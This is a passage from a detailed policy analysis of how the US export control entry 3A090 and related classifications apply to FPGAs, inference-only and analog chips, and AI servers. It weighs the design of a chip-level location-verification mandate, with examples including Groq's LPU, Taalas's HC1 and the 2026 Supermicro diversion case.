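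Look-up tables could put the VC1902 over the threshold. AMD Xilinx claims they can perform 29 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 112 trillion 4-bit ones. The 8-bit figure brings the chip's TPP to about 1,405, and the 4-bit figure to about 1,620. The higher total assumes that each part of the chip is counted at the bit length that gives it the highest TPP. The instruction to add up the TPP of every processing unit seems to allow that, but 3A090 doesn't address it directly.

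The VC2802 is easier to classify, although the speed AMD advertises gives too low a TPP. The chip has 304 AI engines of a newer type, and AMD lists each at 512 8-bit operations per clock cycle. At 1.3 gigahertz, that is 202 trillion operations per second, the advertised figure, and a TPP of about 1,616. But the engines do twice as many operations, 405 trillion per second, when they multiply an 8-bit number by a 4-bit one. Because 3A090 uses the bit length of the longer input, these also count as 8-bit operations, and the TPP rises to 3,240.

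One package for the VC2802 measures 35 by 35 millimeters. Unless AMD stacks the dies, their total area can't exceed 1,225 mm², so the performance density is at least 2.6. The VC2802 therefore meets at least b.1 if it is a datacenter product. An exporter who looked only at the headline figure might think the chip was 1% over the lowest threshold and that its coverage depended on an unpublished die area.

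The table adds two chips from AMD's Premium series, which has many more DSP blocks. The VP2802 also has AI engines. In *Versal Adds AI To Premium Line*, Gwennap reports a peak of 157 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

| Chip | TPP of AI engines | TPP of DSP blocks | Total without look-up tables | Total with look-up tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC2802 | 3,240 | 73 | 3,313 | about 3,570 |
| VP2802 | 1,256 | 790 | 2,046 | about 3,720 |
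| VC1902 | 1,064 | 109 | 1,173 | about 1,620 |
| VP1802 | None | 792 | 792 | about 2,470 |

The Premium figures are estimates that assume the chips' DSP blocks and look-up tables run as fast as the VC1902's. On that assumption, the VP1802 performs about 207 trillion 8-bit operations per second, close to the 206 trillion Xilinx claimed.

Performance density may still keep the Premium chips outside 3A090. eeNews Europe reports that AMD's Premium chips with AI engines use a 7-nanometer process, so their whole logic dies count toward the area, including the wiring and configuration memory that make the chip programmable but do no arithmetic. If the performance of its look-up tables is not counted, the VP2802 would fall outside 3A090 if its dies totaled more than about 639 mm², which is likely for such a large device.

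Altera's FPGAs seem to be further below the threshold. In a comparison with its own VC1902, AMD puts the Agilex AGF027 at 61 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a TPP of 488. AMD competes with Altera, so its figure may be too low, but the true figure would have to be about three times as high to reach the threshold.

Counting look-up tables gives the strangest result for AMD's VP1902, which chip designers use to test designs before manufacture. AMD (2023) lists 6,864 DSP blocks, which give a TPP of about 380, and 8.46 million look-up tables. If all those tables were configured as 4-bit multipliers as fast as the VC1902's, the total TPP would be about 4,590, close to the threshold for gaming cards. No customer would sensibly use the chip this way.

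### Nearly identical chips for different markets

AMD sells another Versal chip, the VE2802, with the same numbers of AI engines, DSP blocks and look-up tables as the VC2802. It belongs to the AI Edge series, which AMD promotes for jobs such as processing camera, radar and lidar data. Its TPP is below 4,800, so 3A090 does not cover it if AMD designs and markets it only for such uses.

The VC2802 has a weaker case. The 2022 data sheet listed datacenters first among the markets for Versal chips, while AMD now refers only to "many markets". AMD also promoted the older VC1902 with results from the datacenter division of MLPerf, a standard AI benchmark. General statements about a product family make it hard to tell which of its chips are datacenter products.

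The TPP of the newer 2VE3858 depends on which number format is used. AMD advertises 184 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 1,472. It also advertises 369 trillion in MX6, a format in which groups of numbers share part of their encoding and each number takes up an average of 6 bits. Counting MX6 as 6 bits gives a TPP of about 2,214, but 3A090 doesn't define the bit length of such a format.

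AMD markets the 2VE3858 for cars, robots and medical imaging, so the difference shouldn't affect its classification. But the chip has 36 billion transistors, according to AMD (2024), so a foundry exporting it in 2026 would need AMD's figures to overcome the presumption in Note 1.

### What the older FPGA entries measure

The entries the commenter preferred are based on a chip's connections rather than its arithmetic performance. 3A001.a.7 covers field-programmable logic devices with more than 700 single-ended digital inputs and outputs, or with serial links that can carry at least 500 gigabits per second in one direction. 3A991.d covers devices with between 200 and 700 inputs and outputs and has lighter controls.

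The VC2802's serial links carry 2.1 terabits per second in both directions combined, or about 1,050 gigabits per second one way, which exceeds the 3A001.a.7 limit. Many FPGAs used in telephone networks, radar and test equipment also exceed it, though they do little or no AI work.

A mandate that named these entries would avoid the dispute over look-up tables, since datasheets list the number of connections. It would also cover FPGAs that 3A090 excludes for low TPP. But it would put location checks in a lot of telecom equipment, and a vendor could escape the serial-link condition by removing links from a chip meant for AI.

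A mandate that names only 3A090 would also miss chips that meet the 3A090 parameters but are classified under another entry. If a chip belongs in 3A001 and also meets those parameters, its classification is 3A001.z. BIS added .z paragraphs to nine ECCNs in 2023 so that exporters could identify such products without moving them to another entry. An FPGA can also belong in an encryption entry. Altera's *FPGA A5ED013AB23AE2V Security Category* lists one Agilex 5 chip under 5A002. A more powerful FPGA in that entry could be classified as 5A002.z without the number 3A090 ever appearing on its paperwork. To cover these chips, a mandate needs to refer to the .z paragraphs or to chips that meet the 3A090 parameters "wherever classified".

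### Would a governance feature survive reprogramming?

A feature in fixed silicon would survive, but one in the programmable part might last only until the customer loaded a new bitstream.

Every Versal chip has a platform management controller that starts the chip, loads the customer's circuit and handles encryption and authentication. AMD describes the controller as independent of the main processing system. The controller is the natural place for location verification, because it could hold a secret key and sign replies whatever circuit the customer has loaded. The customer's circuit might still carry messages between the controller and the network, which would let the customer delay or block replies. Delaying a reply would only make the chip look farther from the landmark server that times it. Blocking replies would be a more effective way to evade verification, so the law would have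 to specify what happens when a chip stops replying.

Bitstream authentication lets a chip refuse any bitstream without a valid signature, which shows that the signing key's owner approved the circuit and that nobody has altered it since. The customer normally controls that key, because the purpose is to stop other people from tampering with the customer's equipment. A customer who wanted to remove a governance circuit could therefore sign a bitstream without it.

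AMD could also require its own signature on every bitstream. It would then have to inspect confidential designs or trust a software tool to confirm that the governance circuit was present and working. Defense customers, who buy many FPGAs, would probably refuse.

The authentication hardware can also fail. In 2020 German researchers published an attack called Starbleed, which let them decrypt and alter protected bitstreams for Xilinx's older 7-series chips. Xilinx couldn't repair chips it had already sold, because the flaw was in the silicon.

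Metering would be harder than location verification. Fixed counters could record how many operations the AI engines and DSP blocks perform, but a circuit made of look-up tables has no standard multiplier whose operations could be counted. The controller also can't easily detect whether such a circuit is training a model or filtering network traffic.

Reprogramming does have one advantage for a mandate, because a vendor can give FPGA owners a new circuit to load, whereas it can't add one to a GPU die it has already made. This would suit cooperative customers, such as companies that want to prove where their chips are.

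### How much would leaving FPGAs out matter?

FPGAs probably do a very small share of large-scale AI work. Microsoft used them to run neural networks for its Bing search engine in the late 2010s, but the big cloud companies now rely mainly on GPUs and accelerators with fixed circuits. Matching the peak 8-bit arithmetic of 1,000 H100s would take nearly 10,000 VC2802s.

Slow memory is a bigger problem for language models. The VC2802's maximum memory bandwidth is about 102 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. Xilinx's HBM series puts up to 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory beside the programmable logic, but its highest claimed peak in 2022 was 157 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a TPP of 1,256. FPGAs are more useful for small models that must respond very quickly, or for processing sensor data inside a machine.

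Leaving out ordinary FPGAs would therefore do little to weaken a mandate today. An exemption for all programmable chips would be a mistake, because it could cover the SN40L too. It would also encourage vendors to add a small programmable area to an ordinary accelerator to qualify for it.

A drafter who wants to avoid covering radar and chip-testing equipment could count only arithmetic units built in fixed silicon toward TPP. The VP1902's TPP would then fall from about 4,590 to about 380, while the SN40L's would stay at 10,200 and the VC2802's would still exceed 3,200.

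## Are inference-only and fixed-function chips covered?

3A090 has no exception for inference and applies the same terms to chips that can only run trained models as to chips that can also train them. In Note 3, the Bureau of Industry and Security lists neural processors, in-memory processors and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs, chips designed for one kind of task) alongside GPUs.

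The entry counts only multiply-accumulate steps, which a chip performs both when it trains a model and when it runs one. BIS still had training in mind when it rewrote the thresholds in 2023, and Export Compliance Daily quotes its explanation that the new paragraphs had to reach weaker chips that were useful for training.

### Groq's first chip

Groq, a California startup, designed its language processing unit (LPU) to generate text quickly. Groq (2024) lists 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the first generation, which gives a TPP of 6,000. Its 16-bit figure, 188 trillion, gives 3,008, and the higher value counts. The chip measures 25 by 29 millimeters, or 725 mm², and all of that area counts because its 14-nanometer process uses non-planar transistors. Its performance density is therefore about 8.3.

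The LPU meets both a.1 and a.2, and it would still meet a.1 if Groq sold it only for desktop computers.

Groq originally claimed a higher figure of 1,000 trillion operations per second, a TPP of 8,000, according to *Groq Tensor Streaming Processor Delivers 1 PetaOPS of Compute* (Schor, 2019). The later figure assumes a clock speed of 900 megahertz, so Groq may have planned to run the chip at about 1,200 megahertz. It's unclear whether an early announcement counts as a manufacturer's claim under 3A090. The answer doesn't affect Groq's classification, but it could matter to a startup that announced a datacenter chip with a TPP of 1,760 and shipped one with 1,520.

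### Other inference products

The table uses the vendors' advertised peaks. Cerebras makes each chip from most of a silicon wafer and sells it for both training and inference. The chip's advertised peak probably assumes an eightfold gain from sparsity, so the table divides it by eight.

| Product | Advertised peak (trillions of operations per second) | TPP | Result for a datacenter product |
|---|---|---|---|
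| Cerebras WSE-3 | 125,000 at 16 bits | about 250,000 | Paragraph a |
| d-Matrix Corsair card | 9,600 at 4 bits | 38,400 | Paragraph a |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Ultra card | 870 at 8 bits | 6,960 | Paragraph a |
| Tenstorrent Blackhole p150 card | 774 at 8 bits | about 6,200 | Paragraph a |
| Tenstorrent Wormhole n300 card | 466 at 8 bits | 3,728 | Paragraph b |
| Tenstorrent Wormhole n150 card | 262 at 8 bits | 2,096 | Outside 3A090 |

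Both Wormhole cards use the same die, which measures about 670 mm². The n150 has one die and a density of 3.1, just under the limit of 3.2. The n300 has two dies, which bring its TPP above 2,400, where the density limit falls to 1.6. 3A090 would therefore cover one n300 sold to a datacenter customer but not two n150s, although the two n150s are faster.

Qualcomm's card also meets a.1 only because the TPPs of all the chips on the board are added together. It has four chips, each with a TPP of about 1,740.

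### Why TPP can rank inference chips wrongly

The H20 showed that fast memory can matter more than arithmetic when a chip generates text. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the chip reads nearly all of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) but performs only two operations with each.

A model with 8 billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 8 gigabytes and needs about 16 billion operations per token. An H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes per second from memory, which limits it to about 419 tokens per second, although its arithmetic units could handle about 124,000.

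| Chip | TPP | Tokens per second that memory allows | Tokens per second that arithmetic allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 419 | about 124,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 500 | 18,500 |

3A090 covers the H100 but not the H20. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), but it is about 19% faster for a single user.

The ranking changes when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read each weight once and use it for everyone's next token. In this example, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 users. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 users, and its throughput keeps rising until about 295. TPP is therefore a reasonable guide to inference performance on a busy server, but a poor one when a few users need fast answers.

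These figures exclude the record the chip keeps of each conversation. The chip also has to read that record for every token, and users can't share it, so long conversations make memory more important, even on a busy server.

Groq avoided slow external memory by putting all of the LPU's memory on the die. The first LPU can read 80,000 gigabytes per second, about 24 times as much as an H100, but it holds only 230 megabytes. The 8-gigabyte model would need at least 35 LPUs, with a combined TPP of 210,000, while one H100 could hold it easily. ALCF's *System Overview* describes a Groq system at Argonne National Laboratory with 72 of these chips, which together hold less than 17 gigabytes.

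TPP can therefore understate a chip's value for inference, as with the H20, or overstate it, as with a group of LPUs that needs 13 times the TPP to hold the same model. A mandate could add a memory bandwidth threshold, which would correct for the H20's understated value but not for the LPU's small memory capacity.

### Chips with a model built in

Taalas, a startup founded in Canada in 2023, builds a model's weights into the chip's circuits, so the chip doesn't have to load them. Its demonstration chip, the HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. Taalas claims the chip generates more than 17,000 tokens per second for one user. According to kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, the chip also has some ordinary memory for conversation records and fine-tuned weights, so its owner can adjust the model but can't replace it.

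heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls the HC1 an ASIC, which is one of the categories in Note 3. The difficulty is in working out its TPP.

**What counts as a multiply-accumulate.** The formula describes a multiply-accumulate as D = A × B + C. In Taalas's HC1, B never changes, so the company could argue that the circuit transforms one input instead of multiplying two. That is harder to argue because its chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, says that one transistor can store four bits and do the related multiplication, according to Intelligibberish's *Taalas HC1* (2026).

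In the October 2022 version of 3A090, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted units with "zero or more modifiable weights", which included units whose weights were fixed. Under that version, a unit that combined 1,000 inputs using fixed weights performed 1,999 operations, almost the same as the 2,000 that today's formula would give. BIS dropped the "modifiable weights" wording in 2023. It described the new paragraphs as an expansion of the control, so it probably didn't intend to release chips with fixed weights, but it's unclear whether the current text covers them.

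BestHub reports that the HC1 uses a custom format with 3-bit and 6-bit numbers. If only the weights use that format, it may not determine the TPP, because the formula uses the bit length of the longer of the two inputs. The other input is the data passing through the model, which designers often keep at 8 or 16 bits.

The HC1's die measures 815 mm². At 17,000 tokens per second and 16 billion operations per token, the chip performs about 272 trillion operations per second. The table shows how much the bit length would matter if that were its theoretical peak.

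| Longer input | TPP | Performance density | Result for a datacenter product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 1,632 | 2.0 | Outside 3A090 |
| 8 bits | 2,176 | 2.7 | Outside 3A090 |
| 16 bits | 4,352 | 5.3 | Paragraph b |

The real peak is probably much higher. Llama 3.1 8B passes each token through 32 layers in order, and it normally can't start the next token until it has finished the previous one. If every layer has its own multipliers, most of them are idle at any moment while the chip serves one user. If all 32 layers were working on different users' tokens, the TPP would be about 52,000 even at 6 bits. On this estimate, the HC1 meets a.1.

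The chip also has 53 billion transistors, so TSMC, which makes it, couldn't use the transistor count to overcome the presumption in Note 1.

Exporting a chip like this also exports a copy of the model. That hardly matters for Llama, which anyone can download, but it would matter for a model whose developer keeps the weights secret. Holland & Knight note that the November 2026 rule removed the separate export control on model weights. Under 3A090, a chip containing a secret frontier model would have the same status as one containing an old public model if their arithmetic were the same.

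### Analog chips

An analog chip multiplies using circuit devices that each represent a weight by their conductance, or how easily they conduct electricity. When the chip applies a voltage to a device, the resulting current equals the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and joining the wires adds the currents. IBM Research describes a version that stores each weight in a material that can settle anywhere between two physical states.

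These chips clearly multiply and accumulate, but paragraphs a and b both require "digital processing units". The 2022 entry had a separate paragraph for analog units, which multiplied their trillions of operations per second by 8. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed that paragraph in the 2023 rewrite.

Most analog chips also have some digital circuits, so they would probably satisfy the opening words of paragraphs a and b. It is less clear whether their analog arithmetic counts toward TPP. The TPP formula adds up "all processing units", which suggests that analog units are included. A vendor could argue that the formula only measures the digital units that bring the chip within the entry. Under that reading, a company could exclude nearly all of a chip's AI arithmetic from TPP by doing it in analog circuits.

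A weight with a continuous range of values has no bit length. Data usually enters through a converter with a fixed number of bits, and that number could be used instead, as could the old multiplier of 8. An engineer can still calculate a theoretical peak by multiplying the number of weights in the array by how often the converters can feed it.

None of this matters much for a small chip. Vision Systems Design's *M1076 Analog Matrix Processor* (2022) lists up to 25 trillion operations per second for a chip from the startup Mythic. At 8 bits, that is a TPP of 200. Mythic promotes the chip for edge devices, such as cameras and robots, so the relevant threshold is the 4,800 that applies outside datacenters. A card would need 24 of these chips to reach it.

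Some in-memory processors are digital. The Corsair places digital arithmetic circuits inside its memory, so the formula applies to it in the usual way.

### One-bit and two-bit arithmetic

Some neural networks use only the values +1 and −1, which take one bit each. A chip can multiply two of these values by checking whether they match, and accumulate the results by counting the matches. The 2022 entry expressly counted bitwise operations like these, but the current one mentions only multiply-accumulate computation. These operations probably still count because the result is mathematically the same, but a vendor could dispute that.

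The bit length is one and the peak is easy to calculate. A datacenter chip would need 1,600 trillion one-bit operations per second to reach the lowest TPP threshold, which is easier to reach than it sounds. A standard circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers contains 64 one-bit multiplications. A designer might fit up to 64 one-bit multipliers in the same area, which would raise the TPP up to eightfold, although the circuits that add the results would reduce the gain. The Corsair already shows part of this effect. Its advertised peak is 2,400 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and four times as many at 4 bits, so its TPP doubles from 19,200 to 38,400.

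Intel describes a 2018 research chip from Princeton that could run only one-bit networks and achieved 886 trillion operations per second per watt. A larger chip with the same efficiency would reach a TPP of 1,600 while using less than two watts. One-bit networks usually lose accuracy, so a TPP that high would overstate what the chip could do. The Princeton chip is also analog, so its classification would depend on both open questions.

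Many low-bit designs use fewer bits only for the weights. If the weights can be −1, 0 or +1 and the data has 8 bits, the chip never needs to multiply, because it can subtract, skip or add the data. If this counts as multiply-accumulate computation, its bit length is 8, and 200 trillion operations per second give a TPP of 1,600. If it counts as plain addition, the TPP could be close to zero.

A vendor with one of these designs can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. A governance mandate could avoid the uncertainty by restoring the 2022 language on fixed weights, analog units and bitwise operations, though this would make the definition longer.

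### Nvidia's deal with Groq

In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra. Groq describes the license as non-exclusive. *Nvidia preparing Groq chips that can be sold in Chinese market*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, values the deal at $17 billion, while other accounts put it at about $20 billion.

Nvidia announced its own version, the Groq 3 LPU, in March 2026. Samsung makes it on a 4-nanometer process, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s China-Ready LPUs Could Launch as Early as May; H200 Production Restarts* (2026). Each chip has 500 megabytes of on-die memory with a bandwidth of 150,000 gigabytes per second, and each rack holds 256 chips. The rack helps Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs generate tokens.

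The Groq 3 would meet a.1 if it could perform at least 600 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. Groq's first LPU exceeded that on a much older process, so the Groq 3 probably does too. If so, Nvidia would need a license to sell it in China.

Reuters reported in March that Nvidia was preparing Groq chips for China and would not downgrade them. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, called the story "totally false", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq inferencing* (2026). In August The Information reported that Nvidia planned small shipments by the end of the year, with new software but unchanged silicon, because the chip already complied with US export rules. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end* quotes the company's reply that it had no LPU sales in China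 and no China-specific LPU planned, which doesn't rule out future sales of the standard chip.

If The Information was right that the chip complied, compliance probably meant that the chip could qualify for a license, not that 3A090 did not cover it. The January 2026 limit on memory bandwidth applies to DRAM, the separate memory chips that most accelerators use. The LPU's on-die memory would not count toward that limit, even though its bandwidth is 23 times the limit.

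### Should a mandate exempt inference chips?

Supporters of an exemption can argue that the most serious risk comes from training, because that is how a developer creates a more capable model. A chip that can only run finished models can't be used to train a new one. The HC1 is the clearest case, since its owner can't even load a different model.

An exemption could also help competition. Nvidia dominates training but has more rivals in inference, including several startups. Because development costs weigh more heavily on small companies, a mandate that covered inference chips could strengthen Nvidia's position in that market.

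The main objection to exempting inference-only chips is that training now depends heavily on inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the model's weights. Producing the attempts is inference and can take a large share of the computation. Developers also use existing models to write synthetic data for training other models. A company could do this work on exempt chips and use a smaller number of covered GPUs to adjust the weights.

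Inference capacity also determines how many copies of a model can work at once. Nvidia claims that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, use up to 15 times as many tokens as traditional AI applications. Nvidia sells inference hardware and benefits from a high figure, but inference capacity would still be important if the multiple were much smaller. Someone who stole a capable model would not need training chips to run thousands of agents that search for software vulnerabilities.

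An exemption would also be hard to define. Training uses much the same arithmetic as inference. Most inference chips are poor at training because of their memory, connections or software, and a vendor can change any of these. If the exemption depended on how a vendor marketed a chip, Nvidia could call the LPU an inference chip and sell it without the required feature, even though the LPU works as part of a system built around Nvidia's most advanced GPUs.

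BIS's new license requirement for datacenters has a narrower exemption. The Vanguard USA reports that the requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as the ones online shops use to suggest products. This exemption depends on what the datacenter does, so it would suit a duty on operators better than one on chip designers.

The case against a general exemption seems stronger than the case for one. An exemption for chips whose weights nobody can replace would be easier to defend, because an inspector could verify from the design that the weights are fixed. It should probably apply only if the built-in model is already public. Taalas needs about two months to turn a new model into working cards, so without that condition the exemption could soon cover chips containing the newest private models.

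The burden on small companies is a separate problem, which a mandate could address directly by delaying the duty until a vendor's sales reach a certain volume. Startups would then get relief whether they made training or inference chips, but Nvidia would get none for its LPU.

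## When does a server or computer count as covered?

A server normally counts as covered if it contains at least one chip that meets 3A090. It is usually classified under 4A090, the entry for computers and their parts, or under a .z paragraph in another entry. This matters for a governance mandate because most datacenter accelerators reach their users inside servers, and the company that builds and exports a server often didn't design its chips.

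### How control passes from the chip to the machine

ECCN 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies (such as circuit boards with parts mounted on them) and components that contain a 3A090 chip. Under CSET's broad reading of "integrated circuit", an accelerator card could arguably fall under either 3A090 or 4A090, but it is covered either way.

Many accelerators and servers belong in Category 5 instead, because they encrypt data. Part 2 of that category covers information security, and the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in October 2023 that this includes general-purpose computing equipment with encryption functions. Modern servers routinely encrypt disks and network traffic, and some accelerators encrypt a customer's data so that the cloud company can't read it. A chip that only signs its replies to location checks wouldn't move to Category 5 for that reason, since the main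 encryption entry excludes authentication and digital signatures.

Under the 2022 rule, an encrypting server kept its encryption ECCN but needed the same license as a 4A090 computer. Exporters complained that their compliance systems couldn't handle this, so BIS added the nine .z paragraphs, seven for hardware and two for software. The first example below is a chip that meets 3A090, and the others contain one.

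| ECCN | What the entry mainly covers | Possible .z product |
|---|---|---|
| 3A001 | Specialized electronic components | An FPGA with very fast links and a high TPP |
| 4A003 | High-performance computers | A scientific computer with H100s |
| 4A004 | Optical, neural and systolic-array computers | A neural computer with a covered accelerator |
| 4A005 | Systems that control or deliver intrusion software | A hacking platform that runs on covered GPUs |
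| 5A002 | Products that encrypt data | An AI server that encrypts its customers' data |
| 5A004 | Equipment that defeats or bypasses encryption | A code-breaking computer with covered GPUs |
| 5A992 | Mass-market products with encryption | A gaming PC with an RTX 4090 |

A mandate that names both 3A090 and 4A090 could still miss a rack of H100 servers that encrypt data.

US export filings normally give only the five-character ECCN, so a 5A002.z server would look the same as any other 5A002 product. BIS therefore requires the exporter to put the .z classification at the start of the item's description, a method it borrowed from firearms exports. The commercial invoice must also show the classification, and for a 3A090 chip it must specify paragraph a or b. These markings help foreign buyers recognize what they have received. Under a mandate, the same invoice could also show that a product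 contains a required governance feature.

### One covered chip is enough

The Bureau of Industry and Security applies 3A090 and 4A090 to the performance of a single chip, not the combined performance of all the chips in a machine. It does combine them under 4A003, but that entry uses a measure based on 64-bit arithmetic, which doesn't reflect the shorter number formats that AI chips mostly use.

The table applies this to five machines. It assumes that the RTX 4090D is not a datacenter product and uses Tarnwick's Tack, the inference card with a TPP of 1,500.

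| Machine | Combined TPP | Covered by 4A090 or a .z paragraph? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC with one RTX 4090 | 5,284 | Yes |
| Server with one H100 | 15,832 | Yes |
| Server with eight H20s | 18,944 | No |
| Server with sixteen Tacks | 24,000 | No |
| Server with eight RTX 4090Ds | 37,664 | No |

The gaming PC has the lowest combined TPP, and the server with eight RTX 4090Ds has about seven times as much.

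BIS counts several chips on one card together, so it matters how large a "card" can be. Nvidia's H20 modules plug into a shared baseboard. If that baseboard and everything on it counted as one integrated circuit, eight H20s would easily meet 3A090.a. BIS had to write to Nvidia in April 2025 to require a license for the H20, which suggests it counts each module separately.

One commenter asked BIS to exclude civilian computers that contained a single 3A090 chip, unless someone had built the chip in to avoid the license requirement. BIS refused because companies could use such an exclusion to get around the control on loose chips. It also rejected the claim that 4A090 is a "see-through" rule, meaning one based on the parts inside a finished product rather than on the product itself. In BIS's view, a covered chip changes the computer's technical characteristics, and the computer is then classified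 in its own right.

Creating a covered computer takes very little work. In a related answer about technology controls, BIS said it could treat inserting a card into a slot as "development" or "production". A small shop that installs an RTX 4090 in an ordinary PC and ships the PC abroad is exporting a covered computer, just as Dell is when it exports a rack of H100 servers. A mandate without an exemption for small sellers would give both the same duty.

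Note 2 to 3A090 excludes some chips, such as the RTX 4090D. Under Note 4, as worded in the Bureau of Industry and Security's February 2025 rule, those chips don't count when someone classifies a product under 4A090 or a .z paragraph. Without Note 4, an exporter might worry that a server with RTX 4090Ds met 3A090's performance figures even though the cards were exempt. Note 4 also stops high-bandwidth memory from making a product a .z item under the separate memory paragraph, 3A090.c.

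A server built with RTX 4090Ds is exempt from export controls only as long as the card is not classed as a datacenter chip. If BIS decided that a server builder's marketing counts toward that classification, a builder that advertised a rack of the cards to cloud companies would make the whole rack subject to the controls.

### Routers, switches and appliances

4A090 applies only to general-purpose computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave network security appliances and DNA sequencing appliances as examples of products that it doesn't classify in Category 4. An exporter has to classify an appliance as if it had no 3A090 chip and no encryption. 4A090 probably applies if the appliance would still belong in Category 4.

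A DNA sequencer with an H100 inside therefore falls outside 4A090, although the H100 would be covered if shipped separately. The same approach is harder to apply to a box sold as a "chatbot appliance" with a language model installed. If the owner can replace the model with other software, the box is an ordinary server and BIS should treat it as one. If the seller has locked the software, the seller has a better argument that the box isn't covered, but a buyer may still be able to remove the GPU and use it elsewhere.

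BIS also said it hadn't intended the controls to reach telecommunications equipment, and that a router or switch meeting 4A090's parameters would not be subject to them. But it added that Category 5 Part 2 could cover some of these products, and 5A002.z seems to do that. This paragraph covers products that fall under 5A002 for their encryption and also meet the 3A090 or 4A090 parameters. Many business routers encrypt traffic, so read literally, 5A002.z would cover a router with a covered chip, despite BIS's assurance.

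Few routers today are likely to need that much multiply-accumulate performance. A mandate could still explicitly exempt equipment that mainly carries network traffic, as long as the buyer can't reprogram it to run AI models.

### One server's route to Malaysia

Suppose Tarnwick stops selling its large accelerator, the Anvil, directly to the cloud company in Malaysia. It now sells the chips to a California card maker, which sells cards to a California integrator that assembles the servers. The integrator ships the servers to a distributor in Singapore, which sends them on to the cloud company.

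| Company | What it classifies | What it exports | What it can do about a governance feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnwick | The chip | Nothing | Build a secret key into the chip and write the firmware |
| Card maker | The card | Nothing | Load Tarnwick's firmware and record each card's serial number |
| Integrator | The server | Servers to Singapore | Switch the feature on, install software and record which chips are in each server |
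| Distributor | The server, usually by copying the integrator's ECCN | Servers to Malaysia, as a reexport | Check serial numbers and pass on the records |
| Cloud company | The server, if it later ships or sells it | Nothing while it only rents out computing time | Keep the software running and connected, or stop it |

If the mandate applies at export, Tarnwick has no duty, even though it's the only company that can build the feature into the chip. The duty falls on the integrator when the servers leave California and probably on the distributor when they leave Singapore. The cloud company has no export duty either, although it has the most control over whether the feature keeps working.

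### What integrators add to a mandate

A mandate that covers servers would bind integrators such as Supermicro, Dell and HPE when they export covered machines, even if the chip designer sold them the chips inside the United States. The integrators would then demand chips with the required feature, just as a cloud company with datacenters abroad might.

A mandate could also bind Taiwanese manufacturers such as Quanta and Foxconn, though this is less certain. If TSMC makes a chip in Taiwan and Quanta builds it into a server there, nothing leaves the United States. US export law can still apply under the foreign direct product rules, which cover some goods that foreign companies make with US technology. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security listed 4A090 and the seven hardware .z paragraphs in the advanced computing version of these rules. Whether the rules apply also depends on the destination,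 so a mandate's sponsors would have to decide whether to adopt the same limits or cover these servers wherever they go.

A March 2026 criminal case shows why integrators matter. Federal prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert U.S.-assembled servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Supermicro is not a defendant, but its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) identifies one of the three as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a senior vice president and board member, and another as Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan. The third, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, was a contractor.

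CFO Dive reports that Liaw, Sun and Chang each face three counts of conspiracy, for conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, to smuggle goods from the United States and to defraud the government. Officers arrested Liaw and Sun, but Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

Prosecutors allege that the servers went from the United States through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, then to China in unmarked boxes. The intermediary company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). About $510 million worth allegedly reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. The indictment also alleges that the defendants used dummy servers to mislead inspectors. Prosecutors accuse them of deceiving corporate compliance staff as well, according to Rubenfeld's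 *Deception, 'dummy servers' enabled Supermicro AI diversion scheme, US alleges* (2026). The government still has to prove these allegations.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 the following week, and ZDNet Korea describes the indictment as a decisive trigger.

If the allegations are true, a chip-level check could have helped. An empty box can fool someone who counts servers, but it can't produce a reply signed with a GPU's secret key. If the real servers had stopped replying or had replied from China, investigators would have had a reason to look sooner. The case is also a reason not to rely on the integrator alone. One of the accused was among Supermicro's most senior executives, so dishonest insiders would have too much control if a mandate let an integrator switch on the feature, keep the only records and certify its own compliance.

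### Several duties for the same chip

A chip can cross several borders before it reaches a datacenter. Tarnwick might export an Anvil to a card maker in Taiwan, which sends the card to an integrator in Mexico, which ships the server to Singapore and then Malaysia. A requirement on every export and reexport could then apply to the same chip four times. Each company might have to certify the same feature, and the card maker might have to switch it on before the card is in a server or has an internet connection.

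A mandate could avoid most of this by requiring the designer to supply the feature once and the integrator to make sure it works in the finished server. Later exporters would only have to leave it enabled and pass on the records. The designer's duty would have to cover domestic sales too. Otherwise Tarnwick could sell chips without the feature to the California card maker and leave the integrator to find a solution.

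An integrator that builds servers with accelerators from Nvidia, AMD and a startup might need three verification systems, each with its own software and its own way of reporting failures. A common standard would reduce this duplication and let the startup's chips work with software that large customers already run.

### Dependence on the designer's firmware

An integrator can't solve the problem by writing its own chip firmware, because accelerators typically run only firmware that the designer has signed. The integrator does control the baseboard management controller, a small computer on the server's main board that lets an administrator manage the machine remotely. That controller could answer location checks, but it would prove only the main board's location, because someone could move the GPU modules to another machine without moving the board.

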